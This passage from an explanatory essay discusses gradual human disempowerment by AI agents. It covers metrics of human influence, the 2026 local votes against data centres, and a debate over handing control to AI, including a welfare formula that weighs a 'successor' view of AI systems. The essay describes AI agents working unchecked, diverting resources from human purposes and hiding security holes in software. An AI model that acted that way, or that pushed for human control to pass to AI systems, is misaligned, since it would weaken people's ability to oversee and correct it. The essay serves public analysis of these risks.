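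Such a ban should cost companies little if Davidson is right that AI ownership brings no competitive advantage. Requiring people to approve important decisions would cost more, because it slows a company down. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it, and that a country with strict rules may fall behind others. They expect limits on AI influence to be mostly stopgaps. On that reasoning, governments should find it easier to stop AIs from owning property than to require human approval of important decisions.

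### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want statistics that would reveal the drift early. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws become, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them.

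Most of these measures would show how much people use AI, but not whether it serves them. AI's share of GDP would rise whether agents built affordable houses or computers that nobody wanted. Unsupervised spending would include an agent's purchases of the groceries a family wants. It might also leave out the worst cases, because a company could have an employee approve every payment without reading it, and those payments would count as supervised. Measuring how much final demand goes to households would be more informative, but even that wouldn't show whether the goods are any use to them.

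Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, the chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus and another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud admitted it would be very hard to define. To measure whether people still have influence, researchers have to know what a group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Changes in policy might offer a partial test. If voters demanded more housing and less computing, and a government passed laws to match, researchers could measure how much construction shifted in response over the next few years. If such responses weakened over several decades, that would be a more direct warning of lost influence than a rising AI share of GDP.

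Better forecasts could also give people more time. Duvenaud described a project with the AI researcher Alec Radford and others to train a language model only on text from before 1930 and ask it to predict newspaper headlines from 1940. Researchers can compare those predictions with what happened, improve the method, and use it with a current model to forecast the next ten years. The method may work less well if AI changes society in ways that have no precedent in the old newspapers.

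### The votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that all but one went against the data centres. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four communities there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building new ones.

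The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected tighter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the measure wouldn't have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre already planned there, and that the mayor, who opposed the measure, objected to calling the result a simple referendum on data centres. Supporters of the measure said a campaign against it played a major role in its defeat (Minot Daily News, *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

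Opposition to data centres has also reached state politics. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor of Texas had called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. A newly elected senator from Texas wants to end a data centre tax exemption that could cost the state about $3.3 billion.

These votes are evidence against the idea that people will accept whatever AI companies build. Voters acted while most of them still had jobs, and they objected to the use of land, water and electricity, the resources over which machines and people are most likely to compete. The companies lost nearly everywhere, even though they had far more money than the towns.

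The votes are weak evidence, though, that people could correct a drifting economy. The United States has nearly 20,000 municipalities, and measures probably reached the ballot where opposition was already strong. Some of the questions in Illinois were only advisory. A company that can't build in Piqua can build somewhere else, perhaps in another country. The voters' reasons were also mostly local. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Voters might have approved a quiet data centre that lowered everyone's electricity bill, even if its agents served only each other.

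The voters could also see a building and object to it. They couldn't have voted in the same way on a pension fund that gradually served its members less well, or on a fall in households' share of production. And the governments that counted the votes still need their citizens' work and taxes, so the result can't show what governments would do if they didn't need either.

### Whether a handover would be bad

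Davidson questions the assumption made so far that losing control is a failure. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and faithful AI might be better on every count. If it understood what people wanted and was better at achieving it, letting it decide could increase their effective control, much as a patient has more control over her health if a good surgeon operates than if she operates on herself. Refusing to hand over decisions could then be a grave mistake, which Davidson compares to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

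A government serves millions of people, and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* asked whom its AI systems would be loyal to. If they are loyal to the state as an institution, elected officials may sign whatever the systems propose. If they are loyal to the president, the country becomes a personal dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the systems' goals, or why systems loyal to the state wouldn't pursue its official purpose of protecting the people. The second question is a strong objection only if that purpose has a precise meaning, but "protecting the people" can justify a hospital or a curfew, and someone has to choose between them.

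Davidson wants AI systems to make decisions for human ends. A more radical view is that AI systems could be humanity's successors and that their own goals might have value. Catalini and colleagues include both views in what they call a dynastic welfare function, which adds up the welfare of present and future generations:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [U(C) + λV(X)] dt

Here U(C) is what people get out of their consumption C, and V(X) is the value to AI systems of the resources X that leak away from human purposes. The factor e^(−rt) gives less weight to later years, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI systems' benefit counts. At λ = 0, the parasite view, AI is only a tool and the leak is pure waste. At λ = 1, the successor view, the leak is more like an inheritance. Suppose a change lowers U by 40 a year and raises V by 80. Welfare then falls by 40 a year on the parasite view, rises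 by 40 on the successor view, and stays the same at λ = 0.5.

The formula shows how much depends on λ, but a separate question about V is easy to miss. Even if we cared about AI systems as much as people, a transfer wouldn't be worthwhile if the systems got nothing out of it, and nobody knows whether they can benefit from anything. Elsewhere in the model, X is the harmful part of agents' unchecked work, such as software with a hidden security hole. It's hard to see how such work would be good for any AI system, even one that could enjoy things.

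Catalini and colleagues hope people can avoid the choice by using AI to extend their own abilities, so they can keep checking what agents do. They suggest that such people and very advanced agents might come to agree about how the world works, but admit that this agreement wouldn't give people and agents the same goals, just as a predator doesn't share the goals of a less intelligent animal.

Duvenaud wants people to stay in control for now, whatever turns out to be valuable. If some other kind of being deserves the future, people who are still alive and flourishing can decide to create it. Wiblin objected that a future could be good even if no human ever endorsed it. Duvenaud agreed this was possible but thought that if humanity died out, something else had probably gone horribly wrong too.

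Keeping the choice open seems sensible because people can hand over control later but may not be able to take it back. Waiting could also do harm, if faithful AI would have prevented wars or cured diseases in the meantime. Some handovers are easier to reverse than others. A city could let AI agents run its hospitals for five years while keeping enough trained staff to take over again, and it would learn something about the agents' loyalty before deciding what else to give them. But a city under pressure to save money would be tempted to let those staff go.
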